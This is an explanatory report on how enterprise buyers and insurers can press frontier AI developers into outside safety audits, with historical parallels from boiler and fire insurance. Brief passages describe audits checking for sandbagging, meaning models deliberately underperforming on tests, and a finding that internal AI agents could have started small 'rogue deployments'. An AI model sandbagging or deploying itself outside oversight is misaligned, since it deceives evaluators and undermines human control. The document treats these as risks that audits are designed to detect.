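# Using corporate purchasing and insurance to press for verifiable AI safety audits

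## Background: how a customer or an insurer can demand an audit

In an AI safety audit, a qualified outside party systematically tests an AI company's safety claims and practices against evidence and reports a conclusion. Governments can require audits by law, and private companies can press for them by refusing to do business without one. Enterprise buyers (large organisations that buy AI for their own operations or products) and insurers that cover the makers and users of AI are well placed to do this. The pressure matters most for frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI systems at or near the state of the art.

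### What the buyer cannot see

A bank that licenses an AI model can measure how fast the model answers and what it costs, but it cannot easily find out whether the developer tested the model for dangerous behaviour, how hard the testers tried, or whether the developer withheld bad results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of frontier developers, describes how this puts careful developers at a disadvantage. They spend more on safety, while less careful developers can make similar claims for less money. Buyers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay careful developers more, so the less careful ones gain market share over time, a problem economists call adverse selection.

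The economist George Akerlof described the mechanism in 1970, using used cars as his example. As *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) summarises his argument, buyers would pay more for a good car than a bad one, but because they cannot tell which is which, all the cars sell at a single price. Suppose that half the cars are good, and that a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and a bad one $4,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart offers about $7,000. Owners of good cars who want at least $8,000 withdraw, buyers realise that mostly bad cars remain, and the offer falls towards $4,000. The good cars go unsold, although buyers would have paid $9,000 for one with proof of its condition. An honest seller cannot solve this by saying the car is good, because the buyer has no reason to believe it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts an outside car inspector's fee among the costs of getting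 round the problem.

In theory, if sellers can prove quality at no cost, all but the worst gain by doing so, because buyers take silence as a bad sign. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that sellers often disclose selectively or bury the unfavourable parts. It also reports an experiment on an artificial AI market, in which participants worked on three tasks over ten rounds, including spotting deceptive hotel reviews. In each round, they could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without any information on quality, participants used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. When the researchers showed each system's accuracy, but not a second score for the quality of its data, participants avoided poor systems well enough to offset a doubling in the number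 of those systems. When both scores were shown, participants still handed over only about 58% of decisions, to systems that were right 90% of the time.

The participants were individuals and the hidden quality was accuracy, so the experiment is not direct evidence about companies that buy AI, or about safety. It does support the narrower point that a partial signal that people can rely on helps them choose.

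Publication alone will not supply that signal for frontier AI. Many of the relevant details are confidential for good reason, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and only experts can interpret them. An auditor can examine the confidential material and publish only a conclusion.

### The vocabulary, with a coffee pot

A *standard* is a written set of requirements against which an auditor can judge a product or an organisation. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use an electric coffee pot to show why the standard matters. If the standard covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element, a pot can meet it and still be dangerous. They also prefer requirements on performance to requirements on design. A limit on how hot the handle may get, unlike a rule that it must be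 wooden, lets the manufacturer choose the material.

Suppose the manufacturer tests the pot in its own laboratory and prints on the box that the pot meets the standard. This is *self-attestation*, a company's own statement, with no outside check, that it meets a requirement. Carnahan and Phelps use the formal term "supplier's declaration of conformity", which also covers declarations based on an outside laboratory's tests. Such declarations are common where a faulty product would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls deter false ones. The European Union's CE mark relies on them for many products. The manufacturer must test against agreed standards, keep the technical documents and accept legal responsibility. For high-risk products, an accredited outside body must also review the design and run tests. According to Brundage and colleagues, retailers ask to see this paperwork and insurers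 use it to price cover, so manufacturers already face private pressure as well as a legal duty.

*Verification* means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. If a manufacturer claims that its electric pot switches itself off after thirty minutes, anyone with a stopwatch can verify it. An *audit* is broader. The auditor might visit the factory, read the test records, question the staff and take a few pots off the production line, then report whether the company's claims are true and whether it meets the standard. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier developers combine verification of the developer's claims with evaluation against standards, at four levels of confidence called AI Assurance Levels. They include evaluation because an auditor has little to verify when a company makes few claims.

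*Certification* is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard, for a stated scope and period. A certificate for this year's electric pot does not cover next year's pot with a new heating element, so certifiers repeat some of their checks, for instance on pots they buy in shops. AI products change much faster than kitchen appliances, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

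What the certificate covers also matters. A *management-system standard*, such as ISO 9001 for quality, sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes. A cookware factory can hold an ISO 9001 certificate even if the certifier has never tested one of its pots.

*Accreditation* is formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) develops standards such as ISO 9001 but does not issue certificates. It advises customers to check whether a certifier is accredited, but adds that accreditation is not compulsory and that an unaccredited certifier may still be reputable. Accreditation bodies are the last level of checking, so they attest to their own compliance, according to Carnahan and Phelps, and assessment by their peers adds some confidence.

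A large buyer could test a product itself instead of relying on an outside auditor. Standards Portal, a guide to standards, lists this as a recognised approach. But few buyers have the staff to test a frontier model, and fewer still have access to the developer's internal records. A shared audit spares each of them the work. However, NIST notes in a presentation on secure software that an outside assessor has a financial interest in the assessment, though none in the sale.

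### The levers

The most direct way for a customer to demand an audit is to make it a condition of purchase. The buyer states in its tender which standard applies, who may audit against it and when the supplier must deliver the report. A supplier without a report cannot win the contract, and one that lets its certificate lapse can lose it. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) give the US military as the largest example. It has a budget of $916 billion a year, and its purchasing rules influence how suppliers design and test their products. They credit Walmart and Apple with similar influence over labour conditions and product quality in their supply chains, but concede that the cost of compliance can keep competitors out. A condition of purchase also has no force against a developer that does not need the customer. Brundage and colleagues name Safe Superintelligence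 Inc. as a developer that does not prioritize business customers.

A buyer often has no contract with the company whose work worries it. For example, a hospital may buy scheduling software from a small vendor that built it on a frontier developer's model. The hospital can use a *flow-down clause*, a contract term that obliges a supplier to impose the same requirement on its own suppliers. The vendor must then ask the developer for an audit. The developer's audit matters because, as Brundage and colleagues argue, an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model as well. But a small vendor may sign the clause and then find that it lacks the bargaining power to get the developer to agree.

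An insurer can make an audit a condition of cover during *underwriting*, when it decides whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. This puts more pressure on applicants that cannot do without the policy, such as firms whose customers or lenders require proof of insurance.

An insurer that offers a lower premium in return for an audit lets the applicant choose whether to be audited. In an invented example, an AI failure would cost the policyholder $20 million, and the yearly chance of one is 1% at careful firms and 2% at careless firms, so expected yearly losses are $200,000 and $400,000. An insurer that cannot tell the firms apart, and covers equal numbers of each, has to charge everyone about $300,000 before its own costs. Careful firms overpay, some of them drop their cover, and the insurer is left with a riskier group than it priced for. This is adverse selection again,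 now among policyholders, and Brundage and colleagues argue that it prevents meaningful cover or pricing for AI until insurers have verified information. With audit results, the insurer could charge careful firms $100,000 less, so an audit costing them less than that each year would pay for itself.

Tomei and colleagues cite commercial property insurance as evidence that premiums change behaviour. When insurers raised prices in areas prone to natural disasters, owners put on new roofs to negotiate better rates. But owners also accepted higher deductibles, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays. Because a higher deductible lowers the premium without preventing storm damage, a lower premium is weak evidence that risk has fallen.

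An *exclusion* is policy wording that removes a kind of loss from cover. It doesn't require an audit, but it leaves the policyholder to bear the loss, which gives them a reason to question the AI supplier or to buy separate cover from an insurer that may ask for an audit. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm and others to sell policies made for it, and they want governments to settle insurers' pending requests for exclusions quickly, one way or the other. While the outcome is uncertain, a company that assumes its ordinary policy will pay has little reason to press its supplier. Many policyholders also use the same few models, so one fault could cause a large number of claims at once. The risk of these *correlated losses* gives insurers a motive for exclusions that no single audit removes.

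### Harm to people outside the contract

Buyers and insurers demand audits to protect themselves. A bank that runs its call centre on an AI model will pay if the model leaks customer data or gives wrong advice about a loan, so it has good reason to ask for an audit of those risks. But the bank loses nothing if a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital's computers. Economists call the hospital's loss a negative externality, because it falls on someone outside the transaction.

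The omission shows up in the formula that Tomei and colleagues use for the value of an AI investment to a company:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the company's expected average return, and λ is how much the company dislikes uncertainty. σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return, which measures how widely it could vary. E(X) includes only private returns unless someone deliberately adds harm to others.

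Suppose a company expects a return of $10 million from an AI system, with a standard deviation of $4 million and a λ of 0.5. The risk-adjusted value is $8 million. Suppose the system is also expected to cause $5 million of harm to outsiders. If the victims have no legal claim, the value to the company remains $8 million, and an audit that led it to remove the danger would be worth nothing to it. If the company is legally liable for all of the harm, E(X) falls to $5 million and the risk-adjusted value to $3 million, or lower if possible lawsuits make the return more variable. The company would then pay up to $5 million, perhaps more, to remove the danger.

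A liability insurer pays what its policyholder legally owes to others, so the premium does not reflect harm for which the policyholder owes nothing. Even where the law assigns liability, a company's incentive to prevent harm weakens once the possible damage exceeds its assets and insurance coverage. A company may also fear a scandal over harm it need not compensate, but the business it stands to lose may be worth far less than the harm.

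This limits what private demand for audits can achieve, as its advocates accept. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. Brundage and colleagues see legally required audits as a hedge against this kind of unpriced harm, but one that could burden developers without a matching gain in safety. They expect insurance to work better for the operational risks of deploying and using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

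### Five questions

Customers and insurers have used these levers on boilers, groceries and payment cards as well as on AI. Five questions allow a comparison between such different fields:

1. Who had the leverage, and what did the other side stand to lose by refusing?
2. What standard did the auditor check, and did it cover the main danger or only the equivalent of the coffee pot's cord?
3. Who chose and paid the auditor?
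4. What followed a failure: a lost contract, a cancelled policy, a fine, or more time to comply?
5. What measurably changed? The number of certificates shows only that companies took part. Accidents, claims or breaches before and after the requirement are better evidence, so long as nothing else that affects them changed in the same years.

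## The 2026 AVERI proposal for audits of frontier AI developers

In January 2026, Miles Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit that promotes outside audits of frontier developers. He had worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years before leaving in October 2024. He complained that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts, so they largely write their own rules (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

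Brundage told Kahn that several groups could force AI developers to accept audits. Large businesses that buy AI models could demand audits to check that the models work as promised and carry no hidden risks. Insurers that sell business continuity cover, which pays when a company's operations stop, could require an audit before they insure a company that relies on AI for key processes. Insurers could also require one before they cover a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Investors could make an audit a condition of their very large investments in these companies.

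Of these groups, a developer's own insurer and its investors deal with it directly. A business continuity insurer deals with the company that uses the AI, so its demand reaches the developer only if that company passes it on. An investor also brings more money than most customers. A $1 billion investment, for example, equals 500 contracts of $2 million each. Brundage added that shareholders might sue if a developer sold shares to the public without having hired auditors and its share price later sank because of a safety failure. He was describing what these groups might do, though he said that insurers were moving quickly and that AVERI talked with them often.

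### Who pays for AVERI

At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Kahn lists its funders as Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the AI Underwriting Company, Craig Falls and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Current and former employees of frontier developers, none of them executives, also gave money. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of the funding and that several developers offered free use of their models. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

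The AI Underwriting Company has a commercial interest in the proposal. It insures AI and writes a standard for AI agents, and Brundage told Kahn that it donated because it sees the value of audits in checking compliance with that standard. Two of its staff co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper that AVERI published at its launch, as did staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, and of UL Solutions, a product-testing company. All of these organisations could gain work if audits became normal. Their arguments still deserve consideration, since people who test AI systems know best what an audit needs, but their interest is a reason to look for independent support for their estimates of how useful audits would be. AVERI does not plan to sell audits, although it runs pilots.

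### A forerunner from 2025

A year before the launch, Tomei and colleagues had made a more general case for governing AI through markets. They discuss insurance, which spreads risk; audits, which produce information; procurement standards, which set out what customers will accept from suppliers; and investors' checks before committing money (due diligence), which steer capital. Because all of these need reliable information, Tomei and colleagues place most hope in standardised disclosure, under which all developers would report information such as incidents, error rates and use of computing power in a common format. AVERI's proposal relies more on auditors who see information that developers do not publish.

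The proposal's examples give limited support to the idea that private pressure works before an accident. Zoom hired the security firms Trail of Bits and NCC Group to examine its video-call software after the pandemic had brought millions of new users and public criticism of its weak encryption. It then introduced end-to-end encryption. BP's investors pressed for fuller disclosure of its risks after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when the company had already lost $105 billion (55%) of its market value. In both cases outsiders reacted to a danger that everyone could see, whereas AVERI needs customers and investors to act on dangers that are still hidden.

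Tomei and colleagues also offer a reason why some buyers may never ask. In their formula for risk-adjusted value, they let λ change with I, the gap between what the seller knows and what the buyer knows:

λ(I) = λ₀ · e^(s·I)

Here λ₀ is the company's dislike of uncertainty when it has full information, and s is how it reacts to lacking information. The company in the earlier example expects a return of $10 million with a standard deviation of $4 million. If its λ₀ is 0.5, it values the system at $8 million with full information. If I is 1 and s is 0.5, missing information makes the company more cautious, so λ rises to about 0.82 and the value falls to $6.7 million. An audit that closed the gap would add $1.3 million to what this buyer is willing to pay, which gives the developer a commercial reason to commission one. If s is −0.5 instead, missing information makes the company bolder, so λ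 falls to about 0.30 and the value rises to $8.8 million. An audit that closed the gap would then lower the value to $8 million. The numbers are invented, but Tomei and colleagues expect companies to underestimate their own aversion to risk when a technology is fashionable. Demand for audits could therefore be weakest during a boom, when developers are growing fastest.

### What the auditor would examine

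Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent deleting important files; poor information security, which could let someone steal a model; and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. For each risk, the auditor would judge the developer against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

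Brundage and colleagues also want the auditor to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and decision-making, because an accurate finding about one product can give a false picture of the developer. A developer runs many models at once, and the auditor may see only the safest ones. The developer may also change a safety filter the week after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm as part of an agent that uses other software. A developer may protect its public product well but store the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, where a thief can reach them. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes abstraction errors.

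Buyers may not want to pay for an audit as broad as AVERI proposes, so they may ask for a narrower one if they write the requirement. A bank mainly needs to know about the model version it has licensed. It has less reason to care about an experimental model the developer uses only internally, even if that model poses the greater danger to the public.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit can be a three-week test or a permanent inspection, and a buyer who reads only that a developer "passed an audit" cannot tell which. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to make the difference clear. Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates are very uncertain, and the dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments starting soon.

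| Level | Duration | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Already possible | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months, at least | Early to mid-2026 | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Possibly early 2027 | Perhaps several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Possibly late 2027 | Perhaps several million dollars a year |

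At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system. The developer lets the auditor query several versions of the model, read its intermediate written reasoning, and switch safety filters on and off. It also provides an organisation chart, written statements and a limited set of internal documents. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, tries to bypass the safeguards and interviews a few key staff. This can reveal dangers that standard tests bring out, such as an ability to write working code for a cyberattack, and glaring gaps between the developer's policies and its documents. It cannot reveal capabilities that only skilled prompting would bring out, or whether staff ignore written procedures. The auditor relies on the developer's statements for much of the rest. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this would not be called an audit in some other fields.

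AAL-2 relies less on the developer's word. The auditor gets a partial view of the model's inner workings, samples of the training and testing logs, records of the developer's computing use, and the full text of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The auditor can repeat some of the developer's tests to see whether it ran them as described. The auditor also looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, uses statistical signatures to check that the model under test is the one customers receive, and interviews staff in several departments to learn how the company makes decisions in practice. An AAL-2 audit can expose carelessness, selective reporting of good results, and safety rules that nobody follows. It still depends on the samples being representative and the company not trying to deceive the auditor, so it could miss a secret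 training run.

For a buyer, this is the most useful difference between the two lower levels. A developer with excellent paperwork and poor habits could do well at AAL-1 but would have much more trouble at AAL-2.

AAL-3 gives the auditor access to the whole company. The lead auditor stays for years, has full access to every model and to the training data, and can examine any decision or interview anyone relevant. Automated monitoring checks for changes in how models behave and for undisclosed training. The certification lapses or drops to a lower grade when something important changes. The auditor should catch most concealment, but could still miss a scheme that tampered with the monitoring equipment or involved several parties. Someone other than the developer must pay the auditor.

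At AAL-4, the auditors assume that a rich and determined company may be cheating. Several independently selected teams make unannounced inspections, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying a US-China agreement on AI safety. An unknown flaw in the cryptography or a new method of evasion could still defeat the auditors.

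The immediate recommendation is AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. Audits at either level are unlikely to detect a well-planned fraud. Brundage and colleagues do not insist that someone other than the developer pay for audits at these levels, but they want the industry to make progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. MINT Research reports that Brundage has since suggested a common fund paid for by the industry, or a rule that developers pay the auditor but do not choose it.

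### Progress since the launch

It is unclear whether any developer has undergone a full AAL-2 audit. Brundage and colleagues count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. The closest to AAL-2 may be the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than outside evaluators had previously had. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", but could not have made them highly robust. The exercise assessed risks from AI that developers use internally, which is a narrower scope than the four kinds of risk AVERI wants audits to cover. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise for August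 to October 2026.

AVERI's own pilot, in the summer of 2026, addressed a practical obstacle to audits. An evaluator who sends test questions to a developer's model reveals them to the developer, which could train later models on them. Giving the evaluator a copy of the model would avoid this, but the developer would risk losing its most valuable secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an alternative that Google tried with AVERI and other partners. The test runs inside a protected computing environment, where the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see the questions. AVERI used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, on unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. OpenMined, which supplied the software, describes the test in *PySyft used for first double-blind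 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

The pilot covered one model and gave customers no result to use, because AVERI sent its findings to Google in confidence and the partners published the method without a safety score. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment for the work. The method still required some trust in Google, since the evaluators could not inspect all the code and Google's own services verified that the environment was secure. The secure environment added less than 5% to the computing required, and most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review. Later audits may cost less if developers and auditors can reuse the same agreements instead of negotiating each one from scratch.

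AVERI's staff have helped write a first standard for outside evaluations of AI, and one of them has published a tool for judging the quality of AI benchmarks. Brundage calls the standard an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" that specifies what auditors and developers should do in particular circumstances. Without one, a purchasing department that wants to require AAL-2 in a contract can copy only a general description of it.

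Developers' own commitments had not ensured independent audits by July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits, but finds that the safety frameworks of five leading developers, including Anthropic, sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

### What governments could do to raise demand

Two of the eight recommendations in *Frontier AI Auditing* are meant to strengthen private demand. In Recommendation 5, on insurance, Brundage and colleagues ask governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI-related harm. They also want government purchasers to require that frontier developers hold explicit cover for it, under either a special or a general policy. They argue that insurers with strong market positions may otherwise put off hard decisions for too long, and note that the US government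 helped settle similar confusion over cyber insurance.

The effect on audits would be indirect. Companies that know which losses they must bear themselves would prefer audited models, which would give developers a reason to be audited. Brundage and colleagues say this depends on audits giving insurers valuable information about safety and on some AI risks currently being uninsured. If a government required explicit cover but set no minimum amount, a developer could buy a policy that paid at most $5 million. An insurer with so little at stake might not think a $1 million audit worth requiring.

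Under Recommendation 6, which is more direct, a government would buy AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence only from developers that had undergone a frontier audit. The tender would specify the assurance level, the risks to cover and the accreditation the auditor must hold. Brundage and colleagues see this as a middle course between doing nothing and requiring audits of the whole industry. It could also give auditors steady work, so that more of them are available when private buyers start to ask for audits.

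Brundage and colleagues doubt that purchasing power will be enough. Some developers have little interest in business customers, some do not sell to governments, and others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. They find it unclear how much discipline the market can impose without binding rules in a young industry where profits may be years away. A developer that lives on investors' money can afford to lose some customers, but it then depends more on its investors, who could ask for an audit themselves.

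### How much leverage one buyer has

A shared audit could cost a developer's customers less than separate checks. To use invented figures, if 500 companies each spent $50,000 on their own safety checks of the same developer, they would spend $25 million in total, while one shared AAL-2 audit would cost about $1 million.

The real saving would be smaller than $24 million. Each buyer must still test the model in its own business, because an audit of the developer cannot show whether a hospital has connected the model safely to its patient records. If that work takes up half of each buyer's budget, the audit replaces only $12.5 million of checks. If the auditor also had to do the whole audit four times a year to keep up with changes to the model, the audits would cost $4 million and the buyers as a group would save $8.5 million, which is still a good bargain.

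A buyer acting alone would pay $1 million for an audit to save at most $50,000, so it would rather have the developer pay. But if the buyer's contract is worth $2 million a year and the developer takes in $65 billion, the contract is about 0.003% of the developer's revenue. Losing it would barely affect the developer, while the buyer might lose a tool its staff depend on.

The percentage slightly understates the buyer's leverage, because the audit fee is also a tiny share of the developer's revenue. A profit-maximising developer should compare the profit it would lose with the cost of the audit. If half of the $2 million is profit, losing one customer costs the developer $1 million a year, about the same as an AAL-2 audit. If the fee were the audit's only cost, the threat of losing one customer would almost be enough to justify it.

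An audit probably costs the developer more in other ways than in fees. It takes up senior staff's time, may delay a release, exposes trade secrets to outsiders and might end in a damaging report. Suppose the developer puts these costs at $50 million. It should then agree to the audit if it expects to lose more than 51 such customers if it refuses. Contracts with 51 customers total $102 million, or about 0.16% of its revenue, so a fairly small group of buyers could have leverage, provided the developer believed they would leave. A developer with something to hide would put the cost of a damaging report much higher, so the companies that most need an audit would also hold out the longest.

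Buyers would have more leverage together than alone, but pooled demand is hard to organise. The 51 companies would have to agree on the auditor, the assurance level and the deadline. Each would do best if it kept its own contract while the other 50 held out, since it would benefit from the audit whether or not it took part. Competition law may also limit how far rival companies can agree to boycott a supplier. An insurer avoids much of this difficulty because it can write the same condition into thousands of policies without the policyholders having to agree with one another. However, an AI user can often buy cover from another insurer that doesn't impose the condition.

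If many buyers suddenly demanded audits by the same date, there would not be enough qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding the impossible encourages corner-cutting. The result could be many superficial reports that satisfy purchasing departments.

Regulated buyers, such as banks and hospitals, could make a more credible threat. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help developers win their business, partly because a buyer could later use the audit to show that it had taken reasonable care. If a regulator went further and forbade banks to use unaudited models, a developer could not win a bank over with a discount, because the bank's purchasing manager would have no power to accept it. But most of the pressure would then come from the regulator, through the bank. The developer might also offer banks a separate, audited version and leave the rest of its business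 unexamined. Only a requirement that covers the whole company, as AAL-2 begins to do, would prevent this.

Buyers can also threaten to switch to another developer. Tomei and colleagues expect competition to spread good practice, because a developer that reduces its risks wins contracts and cheaper capital, and its rivals copy it. But this requires an audit to be worth more to the buyer than the trouble of switching. A company that would spend $300,000 adapting its software to another model and save $50,000 a year on safety checks would need six years to recover the expense. It will probably not switch unless it fears a costly accident. Companies that are choosing their first supplier, or that already use models from several developers, avoid this expense. They could favour an audited developer at little cost if its models are about as good as the others, but at least one leading developer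 must have the kind of audit they want.

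## Fire and boiler insurers: inspection as a condition of cover

Private demands for safety inspections go back to the textile mills of New England. In 1822, Zachariah Allen built a woollen mill in North Providence, Rhode Island, with stone walls, fire doors, a sprinkler system and a fire pump. When he asked for a lower premium, his insurer refused because it used premiums from good risks to subsidise bad ones, according to Small State Big History, a website on Rhode Island's past. During the depression of 1835, rates rose for all mill owners, regardless of their past losses, according to Hagley, a business history library.

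Allen was overpaying, like the careful firms in the earlier example of adverse selection. In 1835, he and other careful owners founded an insurer, the Manufacturers' Mutual Fire Insurance Company. A mutual belongs to its policyholders, so they save money whenever it prevents a fire. The company accepted only factories with adequate fire protection. Its members paid less than other insurers would have charged and had fewer losses, according to *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*. An owner who refused to install fire doors could still buy cover elsewhere, so the company's leverage came from its lower price.

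Inspectors gathered the information for these decisions. The Henry Ford's *Manufacturers Mutual Fire Insurance Company Records* describes the maps they drew, which showed the activities, machinery and number of workers in each part of a plant. One mutual could not cover the loss of an entire factory, so Allen formed a second in 1848 and helped set up others around New England.

### Boilers in Manchester and Hartford

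British engineers first tried inspection without insurance. In 1855, the engineer William Fairbairn and 271 users of steam power founded an association in Manchester to prevent boiler explosions. Members paid £2 to join and thirty shillings a year per boiler, and an inspector examined their boilers and wrote reports. Bartrip explains in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that the reports were only advice and that the association lost nothing if an inspected boiler burst.

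Some steam users wanted an inspector with money at stake, and from 1859 new companies offered inspection and insurance together. The Manchester association objected that insurance would make owners careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. It lost so much business to the insurers that in 1864 it began accepting financial liability for the boilers it inspected.

However, insurers did not always inspect. Bartrip found that owners often took out cover for only a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get a cheap inspection, and that insurers sometimes decided such a small risk was not worth a visit.

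In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold insurance and inspection together. At first its yearly premium was 1% to 1.5% of the sum insured, depending on the boiler's pressure. A plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40 at a pressure of eighty pounds and up to $60 at higher pressures. About fifty years later, Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, reported that inspection took about half of all premium income. He recommended this formula for the basic premium in dollars:

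Premium = 25N + L + 2M + 0.10 · N · M

N is the number of boilers, M is the cover in thousands of dollars, and L adjusts for the inspector's travel costs in the district. A plant with three boilers and $50,000 of cover would pay $75 plus L for inspection and administration, and $115 for expected losses, a total of $190 plus L.

The formula has no term for the condition of the boiler, so a good inspection would not earn the owner a discount. The insurer could still use the findings to refuse cover or to demand repairs first. Fitch argued that cutting the inspection budget risked a disproportionate rise in losses. The insurer paid for the inspection out of the premium, and also paid for the damage if the inspector missed something.

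### How claims became safety rules

Insurers also learned from accidents. Early investigators had little reliable information because British coroners often had no authority to pay an engineer to examine a burst boiler, and juries usually returned a verdict of accidental death. One jury in 1866 still believed that steam could break down into explosive gases, although the boiler had burst because a badly placed opening weakened its shell.

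In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, Marten, the chief engineer of a boiler insurer, gathered records of 1,046 explosions to find out what caused them. He could suggest a cause for 649, though he expected some of his explanations to be wrong. About 60% of the 649 involved worn or corroded metal, faulty construction, or internal tubes that collapsed, usually because they were too weak. An inspector had a chance of finding these faults. But 137 explosions came from excess pressure, for instance because someone had wedged a safety valve shut, which an owner could do the day after passing an inspection. Another 114 came mainly from low water or a build-up of scale.

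Inspectors also needed a rule for deciding when a visible fault had become dangerous. At Aberaman in Wales, people watched two boilers corrode for years and judged the corrosion harmless, until both exploded in 1864. A written minimum thickness for the metal would have left less to their judgement.

Hartford collected and published this kind of evidence. The January 1890 issue of its journal, The Locomotive, printed a table of 8,746 defects followed by descriptions of individual explosions. According to HSB, as Hartford is now known, the "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers. The factory mutuals similarly shared information about fire losses, which their inspectors used to advise other factories in the same industry, according to Wikipedia's *FM Global*.

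### Underwriters Laboratories

An insurer's engineer could visit a mill, but not every shop that sold fire extinguishers or electrical goods. William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected the electrical installations at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. According to Brady, in *129 Years*, he then used money from fire insurers to open a laboratory in the city with $350 of equipment, and signed his first test report on March 24, 1894. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL).

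In 1906, UL began to label safety products it had tested, so that buyers could tell them from ineffective ones. By 1923, more than 6 million fire extinguishers carried its mark, according to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*. A shopkeeper or city building inspector could look for the mark instead of repeating the test.

This worked only if every product was tested the same way. In 1922, for instance, UL introduced a 25-foot tunnel to measure how fast flames spread across a material during a ten-minute test. Because the apparatus and duration were fixed, UL could compare wall coverings, and manufacturers could see whether a new design did better.

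According to *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, manufacturers' fees replaced the insurers' direct funding around 1916. The laboratory's money then came from companies that wanted to sell a product rather than companies that lost money when it caused a fire. The change let UL grow with the number of products, but gave it a commercial reason to please manufacturers. Fire insurers still had a reason to complain if UL's mark became unreliable, because they still paid for the fires.

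### Whether inspection reduced losses

Inspectors found 1,685,920 defects in the ten years from 1906 to 1915, according to figures Fitch took from The Locomotive, and 184,240 of them, or about 11%, were dangerous. Fitch wrote that inspection made the ratio of losses to premiums decline. But he does not compare explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers, and a count of defects cannot show how many explosions the inspectors prevented. Most dangerous defects probably would not have led to an explosion in the same year. For comparison, Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported that in 1880 Hartford counted 170 boiler explosions in the entire country, which killed 259 people.

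In one month of 1869, Hartford had about 2,500 boilers under its care and reported slight damage to one, which it repaired at its own expense, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. James Bryce, the British minister responsible for trade, later put the explosion rate for all British boilers at about one in 2,000 a year. At that rate, 2,500 uninspected boilers would have had about one explosion every ten months, so a month without one is almost no evidence that inspection worked.

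Recorded boiler explosions in Britain rose from 104 in the 1840s to 248 in the 1850s and 483 in the 1860s, after private inspection had begun. Better record-keeping and the spread of steam power explain part of the increase, but Bartrip found that deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines. According to Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, Bryce said in 1895 that the explosion rate was the same as in 1871, but admitted that he did not know how many boilers there were. These figures also combine inspected and uninspected boilers, so inspection could have helped its customers without changing the national rate much.

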